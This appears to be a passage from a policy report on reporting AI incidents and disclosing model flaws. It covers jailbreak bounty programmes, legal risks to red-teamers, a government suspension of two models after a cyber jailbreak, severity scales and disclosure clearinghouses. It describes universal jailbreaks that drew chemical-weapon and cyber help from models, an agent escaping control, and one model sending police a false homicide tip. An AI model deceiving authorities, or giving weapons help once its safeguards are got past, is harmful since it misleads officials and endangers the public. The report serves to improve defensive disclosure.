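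This objection is strongest for control incidents, where outsiders can study how an agent escaped without learning how to hurt anyone. In a toxin case, outsiders could not safely examine the chemistry, but they could examine the developer's conduct, sometimes from dates alone. One of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer, the company noticed in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, which required no technical details.

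A fixed release date would prevent temporary secrecy from becoming permanent. The law could require officials to publish an edited account of each case after 12 months, unless an investigator or a safety specialist gives a written reason to withhold a particular part for another year. The exact period is a matter of judgement, but 12 months is unlikely to be too short, since Anthropic took far less time to publish its accounts of the espionage campaign and the chikungunya platform. Hazardous biological details could stay secret through repeated renewals, but the public would normally learn who ignored which warning.

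A published count of incidents under SB 53 may be zero for years because the law's thresholds are so high. It would be more useful to publish the number of reports of each type, the typical delay between the first alert and the report, the share of reports that proved to be false alarms, and the number of cases that officials are still keeping secret after the release date. Wei and Heim note that incident information can also help evaluate safety measures and estimate risks for insurance. Both uses depend more on comparable figures than on accounts of individual incidents.

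Someone must also check the cases that developers don't report. Suppose a developer closes 500 accounts over weapons-related requests in a year and reports 10 of them. An independent auditor reads a random 50 of the other 490 and finds five that the developer should have reported. That rate suggests the developer failed to report about 49 cases. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 107, but even 16 is more than the 10 cases the developer reported.

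California's expert group argued for this kind of independent check on companies' safety claims in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group drew on examples from consumer products and energy, and called its approach "trust but verify". An auditor of misuse reports would need security clearance, access to the developer's original records and a duty to publish conclusions. The auditor should also disclose when the developer removes anything important from the published text, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach did.

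## How could reporting rules deter vulnerability research?

Reporting rules deter research when they create risks for the person who discovers a vulnerability or the company that learns of it. Developers may mistake a researcher for an attacker, plaintiffs may use a report as evidence against the developer, and officials may respond by withdrawing a product or stopping the research. Most of the evidence about AI is testimony from people who test models. The evidence from ordinary software security comes closer to measurement, but researchers there have mostly studied what governments do with reports, not how many people stop reporting.

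### Researchers who look like attackers

A researcher testing whether a model will help with a chemical weapon has to ask it for that help, often many times and in disguised forms. A developer's filters flag these requests just as they would flag an attacker's. If the developer closes the account, the researcher may open another to finish the experiment, which looks even more suspicious.

A strict reporting rule could close the gap in case A by requiring a report whenever someone persistently seeks substantial help with a weapon and hides the purpose. But most serious testing of safeguards also fits that description, so researchers would have to expect that the police or an intelligence service might receive their names.

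Testing usually breaks a contract too. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that developers' usage policies forbid attempts to obtain harmful answers. Companies often promise not to sue people who report security flaws, but the promise may not cover jailbreaks, because many companies exclude them from their security programmes. Both writers test models themselves. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS Research, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments.

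Longpre and Appel describe similar barriers in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, an essay summarising a 2025 paper by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy. Terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a broad reading of either phrase would rule out much ordinary testing. Longpre and Appel conclude that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, while others tell one developer but not the others whose models share the flaw.

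Criminal prosecution is less likely, but the prospect is frightening. In 2021 the US Supreme Court narrowed the main computer-crime statute, so people who are allowed to use a system do not violate the statute merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. The ruling protects a researcher less if they return under a new name after a ban. Another federal law makes it a crime to distribute information about making weapons of mass destruction with the intent that it be used in a violent crime. A good-faith tester has no such intent but might have to convince a prosecutor of that.

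Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite no case of a researcher being prosecuted for testing a model, but fear of legal action can still deter people. In a 2016 survey organised through the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60 percent of software security researchers said the threat of legal action was a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. Yet 92 percent said they generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure. The 60 percent figure therefore measures worry, and most of the researchers who worried evidently still reported flaws.

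The same may be true of AI. Research by one of the two writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, and FAR.AI has found them in models from every frontier developer. People are still looking for jailbreaks despite the legal risk, though these findings don't show how many others gave up or never started. Legal risk may have more effect on how people disclose what they find, since many publish jailbreaks on X instead of telling the developer privately.

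### What the developers' programmes allow

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both companies pay bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with CBRN weapons. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to tell others what they found.

| Developer | Route for jailbreaks | Terms in August 2026 |
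|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, CBRN | Bounty programme | Researchers must apply; the NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Anthropic, CBRN | Bounty programme | Researchers must apply; they need express consent to disclose even a jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed |
| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5 only) | Open reporting programme | Anyone may report; no NDA and no payment; researchers may publish once they agree the timing and may tell other developers |
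| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No way to describe a method, and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | The bounty programme excludes model issues |
| Meta | None | Any security programme excludes jailbreaks |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep a working CBRN jailbreak secret until the developer has fixed it, but they object that the agreements last after the danger has passed. The agreements also appear to prevent the researcher from telling a government, or a second developer whose model has the same flaw. The researcher in case C could report to one company and then be unable to warn the others.

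Google has given a different reason for excluding jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. It argues that such a programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". The argument has some merit, since variations of a jailbreak often still work after a repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Even if repairs do take a long time, Google would still benefit from hearing about the flaws, and researchers cannot use a "thumbs-down" button to describe how a universal jailbreak works.

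Developers also judge the severity of each submission themselves, and neither CBRN bounty programme shows researchers its scale. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has reason to grade a successful attack as minor. Gleave's organisation has contacts at most developers but still found that they disputed its ratings and set their own timetables for repairs, and an unknown researcher has less leverage.

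There is little evidence that these terms drive people away. When OpenAI opened a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News were mostly critical. One whose interests matched the programme wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". These comments do not show how many qualified people declined to apply, which no one can find out unless OpenAI publishes its application figures.

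### Records that help plaintiffs

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. The email included screenshots and redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

The company may have had too few people reading the mailbox. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also played a part in this kind of silence. A researcher's email can help a plaintiff just as a company's own incident report can, because it shows when the company learned of the danger. Legal scholars warned of this effect as early as 2024.

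Ignoring a report does not protect a company, because the researcher still has a copy of the email. A jury might think worse of a developer that never replied than of one that tried to repair the flaw and failed. It is therefore safer for a cautious legal department to discourage unsolicited reports, or to accept them only from people who have signed an NDA. The pattern of the programmes fits this explanation, but it also fits simpler ones, such as the cost of sorting through thousands of worthless submissions.

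Developers care about liability in general. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier models, and withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. But no published document or former employee's account cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave establishes that a lawyer at any company has ever advised staff to leave a jailbreak report unanswered, so this mechanism is an inference from incentives.

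### Reports that set off penalties

Legal duties can make both the researcher and the developer prefer silence about a flaw, even when both want it fixed. Suppose a flaw has a 1 percent chance of costing the developer $1 billion, and repairing it costs $1 million. The repair prevents an expected loss of $10 million, so learning about the flaw leaves the developer an expected $9 million better off.

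Now suppose that a report to the government follows automatically, with a 10 percent chance of a suspension that would cost $200 million. The expected cost is $20 million, which leaves the developer $11 million worse off than if it had never heard of the flaw. These figures are invented, and a developer that expects someone else to publish the flaw would reach a different answer. But the public faces the same danger whether or not the developer knows about the flaw, so a rule that leaves developers better off not knowing can increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

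Current US state laws do little to deter vulnerability research, because a safeguard flaw alone is not a reportable incident. Broader reporting triggers would deter it more. Under Ortega's proposal, a graduate student's email about a jailbreak could start the developer's 24-hour deadline to notify the government. The student might then become a witness in an investigation, or lose the goodwill of a company whose models they need for their work.

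### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A jailbreak report led to the withdrawal of a product in June 2026. On June 12, a few days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

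The concern came from researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main cloud partners. They had found a way round the safeguards that limit the model's help with some cybersecurity tasks, including finding flaws in software.

Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it. In its statement that night, the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one possible jailbreak, which it described as narrow. It said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and found that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It added that defenders used those abilities every day.

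The government said much less in public. A US official confirmed the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which called it the first known use of export controls of this kind. Officials cited national security but did not publish the evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic maintained. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in calling it minor, but the government was willing to restore the models within three weeks, which suggests that officials came to see the problem as manageable.

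The government let selected public bodies use Mythos 5 again from June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

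One outsider's finding can take a developer's best product off the market, perhaps before anyone has agreed how serious the finding is. That gives developers a reason to keep testers under strict contracts. A competitor could also harm a developer by reporting a jailbreak to the government instead of to the developer. A researcher who only wants a flaw repaired may hesitate to report it if the report could cut off every user of the model, including hospitals and security teams.

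After the suspension, Anthropic opened a cyber reporting programme for Fable 5. The programme has no NDA and lets researchers tell other companies what they find. In its later account of the events, Anthropic argued that the industry needs a consistent way to assess and fix jailbreaks. A company would have been in a stronger position on June 12 if it could show that it received reports promptly and graded them on a known scale.

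Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this pressure explains why Anthropic is open about cyber jailbreaks but not about CBRN ones. Another reason is probably that CBRN details are more dangerous, but that does not explain why the CBRN agreement covers jailbreaks that no longer work. Nobody has shown that the suspension caused any particular researcher to keep quiet, and the only visible change in reporting was an improvement.

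### China's rule of 2021

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a software flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rule encourages independent researchers to report to the ministry but does not require them to. However, they may not normally publish a flaw before the maker has a remedy, and they may not share an unpublished one with any foreign organisation or person except the maker.

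That last restriction would complicate reporting a flaw like the one in case C, because a Chinese researcher could write to each affected foreign company but could not hand it over to a foreign clearinghouse.

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into an enormous number of products. Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the tool, as coordinated disclosure requires. In December the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. Other Chinese firms could see that following the international custom had brought a penalty.

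*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how the ministry shares vulnerability reports with other bodies, some of which have ties to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that carries out hacking operations. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* observed that Chinese state groups were using more previously unknown flaws in their attacks, and judged that this "likely" reflected the first full year of the new rule.

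Microsoft's inference is plausible but rests mainly on timing. The same groups were growing more skilled, and Microsoft could not see which flaws had passed through the ministry. Neither study measures how many Chinese researchers stopped looking for flaws or stopped telling foreign companies about them. Any decline would be hard to attribute to the rule, because the government had already discouraged researchers from entering foreign hacking contests in 2018, three years before the rule.

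The studies do support the narrower conclusion that researchers have reason to think reporting a flaw may put users in more danger if the body that receives reports is connected to people who attack computer systems. A researcher who finds a jailbreak might have the same concern about reporting it to a government that wants to use the model against its enemies.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU imposes a similar but more limited duty. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a remedy is available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

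While legislators were still negotiating the act, more than 50 security specialists objected in an open letter of October 2023. They made three main arguments:

- Dozens of government bodies would have a running list of flaws that nobody had yet repaired, and hackers would try to steal it.
- Governments could use the flaws for spying.
- Researchers would be less willing to tell companies about flaws if a company's first legal duty was to pass the information to the state, and companies would be less willing to work with researchers.

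The letter asked for a deadline of 72 hours after a remedy became available, a ban on using reports for surveillance or attacks, and an exemption for flaws researchers exploited in good faith.

The final text of the act addresses some of these concerns. The duty covers only flaws that a malicious person has exploited, and the act's introductory provisions state that flaws found through good-faith testing should not require a report. The 72-hour notice has to describe only the general nature of the flaw. A national team can delay passing a report to other countries for good security reasons, such as when the finder and the maker are still carrying out coordinated disclosure. But the legislators kept the 24-hour deadline and did not adopt the ban on use for intelligence purposes.

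The exemption removes much of the direct deterrent, since a researcher's email triggers the reporting deadline only if attackers are already using the flaw. The rule may still deter researchers in that case, which is also the most urgent, because a researcher who finds signs of real attacks knows that the report will reach at least one government within a day. The act has been in operation for less than three months, so the prediction that researchers will stop reporting flaws is still untested.

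AI law could borrow the distinction between a flaw that someone has found and one that someone is exploiting. The distinction is harder to apply to chatbots than to other software. A software researcher can usually demonstrate a flaw on their own computer rather than a victim's, but a researcher who gets a chatbot to give instructions for a toxin has done the same thing as a poisoner who gets them.

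### Weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026 the US government asked developers to slow cryptography research that they had themselves reported to it. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The models had found flaws in other people's systems, whereas a jailbreak exploits a flaw in the developer's own model.

According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the discussions began in private over the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and NIST's AI centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

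HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the request would have let some research continue, but only in tightly defined teams that coordinated with the NSA. On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies' judgement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

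Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI three days later. While testing unreleased models, the companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. They were restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods and the exact dates. They described the testing as good practice because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

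Accounts conflict on whether the research has stopped. *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (The Block, 2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that all three companies paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (AFP, in Khaleej Times, 2026) says the joint statement appears to confirm that testing continues. The statement announces neither a pause nor a refusal, so the reports of a pause depend on anonymous sources.

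The NSA is considering stricter rules, according to the same Reuters report. The rules could require security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies, limit commercial models' ability to find weaknesses, and let the NSA see significant results first. Reuters could not establish whether any of these measures will become a formal requirement.

If the NSA had a right to the first look, researchers could not be sure whether their findings would serve defense or attack, because the agency both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. China's rule raises the same concern. The events so far are more reassuring, since the NSA used the companies' disclosures to issue a public warning sooner than the companies had expected. VandeHei considers the cooperation smart and proactive, but likens the NSA's closer scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret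 regulatory regime". Such secrecy could deter research because developers cannot estimate the burdens of reporting a discovery under unpublished rules.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, made the best-known argument against a slowdown. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports close coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of anything that threatens systems in use, but distinguishes caution in publishing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research would give everyone less reason to trust it. No one can assume, either, that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded Duality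 Technologies, which sells encryption products.

The joint statement lends some support to her second point, since two rival companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by The Block, put it more bluntly: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The case for a pause is that even a short lead is valuable if defenders use it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, so delaying an attacker's discovery by several months would protect them for much of the time before then. That lead would be lost if the research were stolen. A company that does no research has less for thieves to take, but it also can't tell defenders as much about which systems to replace first.

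Another set of findings was disclosed more openly. In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its results on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum standards. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts how the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of respected specialists, assessed the work and found no practical break of the standards in use. Anthropic published the papers and the group released its assessment on November 30.

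The secret partly leaked. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's paper on November 29, according to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. By the next morning someone had worked out the title, and rumours had been spreading for days. Still, anyone can now read the papers and check the reviewers' conclusion.

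Outsiders cannot check the undisclosed findings in the same way. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has called the discovery new and valid and sees no immediate danger. His assessment is useful confirmation from a second government, but it does not help engineers decide which system to replace this month. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained of having to rely on "whisper networks" to judge whether its cryptography was still safe.

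The companies' safeguards may affect independent cryptographers more than the reported pause does. Anthropic and OpenAI are changing their commercial models so that they won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. An academic testing a cipher asks for the same help, and a filter often won't be able to distinguish that request from an attacker's. The academic may then turn to an open model from a foreign developer, and nobody at Anthropic, OpenAI or the NSA would learn what the model found.

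## How could researchers report dangerous flaws safely?

Researchers could report dangerous flaws more safely if those reports went through a separate channel from reports of actual misuse, and if reporting a flaw did not by itself trigger an investigation or penalty. Nearly every part of such a system already works somewhere in software security, but nobody has yet combined the parts for flaws related to chemical and biological weapons, where such a system matters most.

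### Two separate channels

Police and weapons specialists need to hear quickly about a person who misuses a model, while reports of a flaw in the model itself need to reach the engineers who can repair it. If one office treats both kinds of report alike, the researcher in case C, who got several models to help with chemical weapons, will look just like the account holder in case A.

Separate channels would protect developers too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safe harbours modelled on rules that can reduce or waive penalties for organisations that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. Some serious or bad-faith cases do not qualify under these rules. A developer that fixed a reported flaw on time could get similar treatment, and would then have less reason to prefer not knowing about it.

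*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool for reporting flaws. Its form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine the later questions and the suggested recipients. If the flaw involves such material, the form ends the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the material can be a crime. The form does not separate testers from suspects, but it would if it also asked whether the reporter produced the result as a test or saw someone else produce it.

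The separation should end when there is evidence that other people are exploiting the flaw. Suppose a developer searches its records for the method in case C and finds that a stranger used it a month earlier to ask about nerve agents. The developer should report the stranger to the police that day, through the misuse channel. The report should leave out the researcher's name, since the researcher has done nothing new.

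The embargo should also be shorter if there is evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security firm VulnCheck normally gives a software maker 120 days before publishing a flaw, but only seven if it determines that attackers are already using it.

A researcher can lose protection through conduct such as demanding money for silence, selling the method or buying an ingredient. The wording of their test requests should not be enough on its own to remove that protection.

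### The wording of a safe harbour

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime statute, according to CyberScoop. The change helps people who look for software flaws, but it is less clear that it helps people who test whether a chatbot will give information about poisons. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major AI developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

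HackerOne (2026), which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour, or promise of protection, for AI research in January. It covers attempts to get past a model's safeguards. According to HackerOne, a good safe harbour applies by default, including to work that researchers did before they sent a report or accepted any terms. The company offering it should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith and may not withdraw the protection afterwards. Research done for extortion does not qualify.

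HackerOne's older safe harbour, which covers ordinary security research, is on by default in every new programme, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting the AI version does not change which reports a programme accepts, so a company can promise not to sue people who find jailbreaks and still refuse to read their reports.

Anthropic's security bounty terms, dated May 2026, differ from this model on the point that matters most to a tester, which is who decides whether a researcher made a good-faith effort. Anthropic decides this in its "sole determination", so the company whose safeguards failed would judge the person who reported the failure. Other terms are generous, including promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which researchers can report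 to a separate email address.

GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, covers two risks that such promises often miss. It promises not to tell law enforcement about accidental or good-faith violations of its policy. It also shares a report's substance with another affected company only after that company promises not to take legal action against the researcher, and it shares the researcher's name only with their written permission. The researcher in Case C needs both protections, because the report will reach developers that have never dealt with them.

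A clause with these features might read: "If you test our models in good faith and report what you find, we will not sue you, ban you or report you to the authorities for the testing. An independent reviewer will settle any dispute about good faith. We may still act on evidence that you meant to cause harm or demanded money."

A developer can promise not to report a researcher to the police, but that promise does not bind prosecutors, foreign governments or other companies. Legislators who require developers to report suspicious users should also exempt good-faith testing, because otherwise the law could force a developer to break its promise.

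### Identity, secrecy and payment

Specialists disagree about whether researchers should have to identify themselves. Longpre and Appel want developers to accept anonymous reports, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to verify everyone who submits a jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymity.

Whether researchers should have to identify themselves can depend on the flaw. Engineers can reproduce most flaws without knowing who found them, so the researcher's name adds little. But if a flaw lets people get an AI's help with a chemical or biological weapon, someone should know who has a working method for exploiting it. An independent clearinghouse could check the researcher's identity once and issue a number, and developers would see only that number.

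A better jailbreak programme could combine features of Anthropic's two. The biological programme offers participants free access to a version of the model for testing, a fixed set of harmful questions to try, and up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). The maximum was $15,000 when Anthropic expanded the programme in 2024. The open cyber programme has no bounty, but it lets researchers publish, which participants in the biological programme need permission to do. Anthropic's descriptions of the programmes do not show how many people have used either.

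The fixed questions make testing safer because testers do not have to invent new dangerous requests and employees can tell a test from a request about something else. A program can use fixed questions, free access and payment without requiring permanent silence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower non-disclosure agreements that would cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. The agreements would also let researchers report the flaw to governments and to other developers whose models share it. Researchers and developers could settle most disputes about what to keep secret by asking whether a stranger could use the detail to get dangerous help. For example, a stranger could use the prompts this way, but not the date on which the developer received the report.

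Anthropic accepts time limits on secrecy when it reports flaws in other people's software. It aims to share the details with defenders after 30 days for severe flaws and 45 days for less severe ones, though a patch or a compelling security reason can change the date. Biological jailbreaks justify more secrecy about the method than most software flaws do, but not about whether the developer fixed them.

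Payment and appeals affect whether researchers use a reporting channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that, without a legitimate and well-paid route, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market. They propose that participating developers jointly fund bounties and let researchers claim public credit once the embargo ends. A researcher who disagreed with a developer's grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and published statistics would include the number of times this happened.

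### Grading the danger

A bounty, an embargo and a government's response should all depend on how dangerous a jailbreak is. After the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the common scale it had promised, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Graders score a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- **Breadth:** On how many kinds of attack does it work?
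- **Ease of weaponisation:** How little effort and skill does an attacker need to turn the method into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** How easily can an attacker obtain the method?

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, graders may raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

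Anthropic illustrates the scale with the Log4j flaw of 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak that let a model find it then would be serious. A jailbreak that let a model find the same flaw today would score zero, because every security scanner detects it and the attacker would gain much less.

This comparison works for one model at a time, but it could fail in case C. If four developers' models share a flaw, each developer can argue that its own jailbreak adds nothing because the other three models give the same help. All four jailbreaks would then score zero, even though a poisoner could use any of them. Graders should ask what a person could obtain without any of the affected models.

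The scale also favours Anthropic, which wrote it, in the June dispute. The company argued then that other available models could do the same things as the jailbroken Fable 5. If so, the jailbreak would get a lower grade on the scale, or even zero. Anthropic may well have been right, but its interest in the answer is a reason for outsiders to help write the final version.

A jailbreak's discoverability score can change overnight. A method scores zero if it takes specialists months to find or if a trusted researcher keeps it secret, but it gets the maximum score once somebody posts it online. Someone therefore has to regrade the jailbreak after a leak.

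The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a different scale a few days earlier in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). It rates a jailbreak by how many subjects it covers, how dangerous the resulting help is, how many people can obtain the method, and how deep it goes. A jailbreak that works for a single answer is shallower than one that lasts through a long task by an AI agent. Adding depth would improve Anthropic's scale, since agents carried out most of the work in the worst cyber cases of 2026. Anthropic's draft also covers only cyberattacks, so a clearinghouse would need another scale for case C.

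CNAS wants NIST's AI centre and the NSA to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce and grade the jailbreaks, and authorise publication. Developers would no longer grade their own failures, but researchers might fear that the NSA would keep a jailbreak for its own use. US law enforcement and intelligence agencies already use the Vulnerability Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or exploit it. Flaws that researchers report to CISA for coordinated disclosure are exempt from that process, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. Jailbreaks that researchers report to any government office should be exempt too.

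### Coordination in practice

The oldest model for a clearinghouse is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if fixing it requires changing a technical standard. It credits the researcher by name, unless the researcher objects, and posts statements from companies that disagree with its assessment. It also promises to answer companies and the people who report flaws within three days.

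CERT/CC has already coordinated a case like case C, though a much less dangerous one, in which two researchers found jailbreaks that worked on services from several developers. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) records that the centre notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18, and X on April 8. It then published on April 25 and named both researchers.

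DeepSeek is the only company with a statement on record. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC wrote in its notice that various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it listed the status of the other six as unknown. CERT/CC could therefore publish without the developers' cooperation, but it could not make them explain themselves. Another weakness is that X had 17 days to respond, while the first five companies had 50.

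FLARE-AI is meant to spare researchers from contacting each company separately. The reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared collect very different information, from seven fields on one OpenAI form to 53 on a form from MITRE, a research organisation. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) point out in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher who finds a flaw affecting a dozen organisations might need a day or more to complete all the forms. FLARE-AI requires six answers and produces one report in a format that computers can process. The researcher then chooses who receives it.

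CERT/CC is one of the organisations that receive FLARE-AI reports. Its experts review the reports and, if a flaw warrants it, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. When FLARE-AI was released in July 2026, it was a public demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, but Longpre and colleagues had not measured whether the tool led to more reports or faster repairs.

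FLARE-AI carries out part of a plan that Longpre and Appel summarised in 2025. They wanted a standard flaw report that lists the model, the time, the steps to reproduce the problem and the policy it violated. The report should also show how often the bad answer appears, because a model can refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. A Disclosure Coordination Center would route these reports to everyone who could help fix the flaw. FLARE-AI supplies the report and the routing, but it has no staff to grade a flaw, settle a dispute or set a publication date.

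Evaluators can set their own terms for disclosing flaws. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, did so in August 2026 when it adopted its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. Transluce generally tells developers in advance about security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks and severe weaknesses in cyber or biological safeguards, and normally waits no more than 60 days to publish. It may also warn other developers whose systems could share the weakness.

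Transluce decides case by case whether to warn developers before publicising behavioural flaws such as flattery or manipulation. These flaws often have no quick fix, and publicity can help people choose a safer product. Transluce may also publish without warning if a developer offers no safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliation, which gives developers a reason to treat researchers well. The policy is too new to show whether developers respond to this incentive.

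Smaller developers do not need to build all this themselves. In July 2026 CISA, the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published advice on working with security researchers. According to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026), a company can use an outside coordinator instead of, or alongside, its own programme. A developer with no chemist on staff has good reason to use an outside coordinator.

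### Case C from discovery to publication

Suppose a clearinghouse with engineers and security-cleared chemists exists in 2027, and the flaw in case C affects four invented developers: Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. The researcher has registered as a tester and received an approved set of questions.

| Date | What happens | Who sees what |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The researcher finds that a method works on Alder's model, and stops | Only the researcher knows the method |
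| March 2 | The researcher reports it to the clearinghouse | The engineers see the method; the chemists see the answers |
| March 4 | Staff reproduce the flaw on all four developers' models, grade it and notify the developers at the same hour | Each developer sees the method and its own model's answers; NIST's AI centre sees the grade and the list of models |
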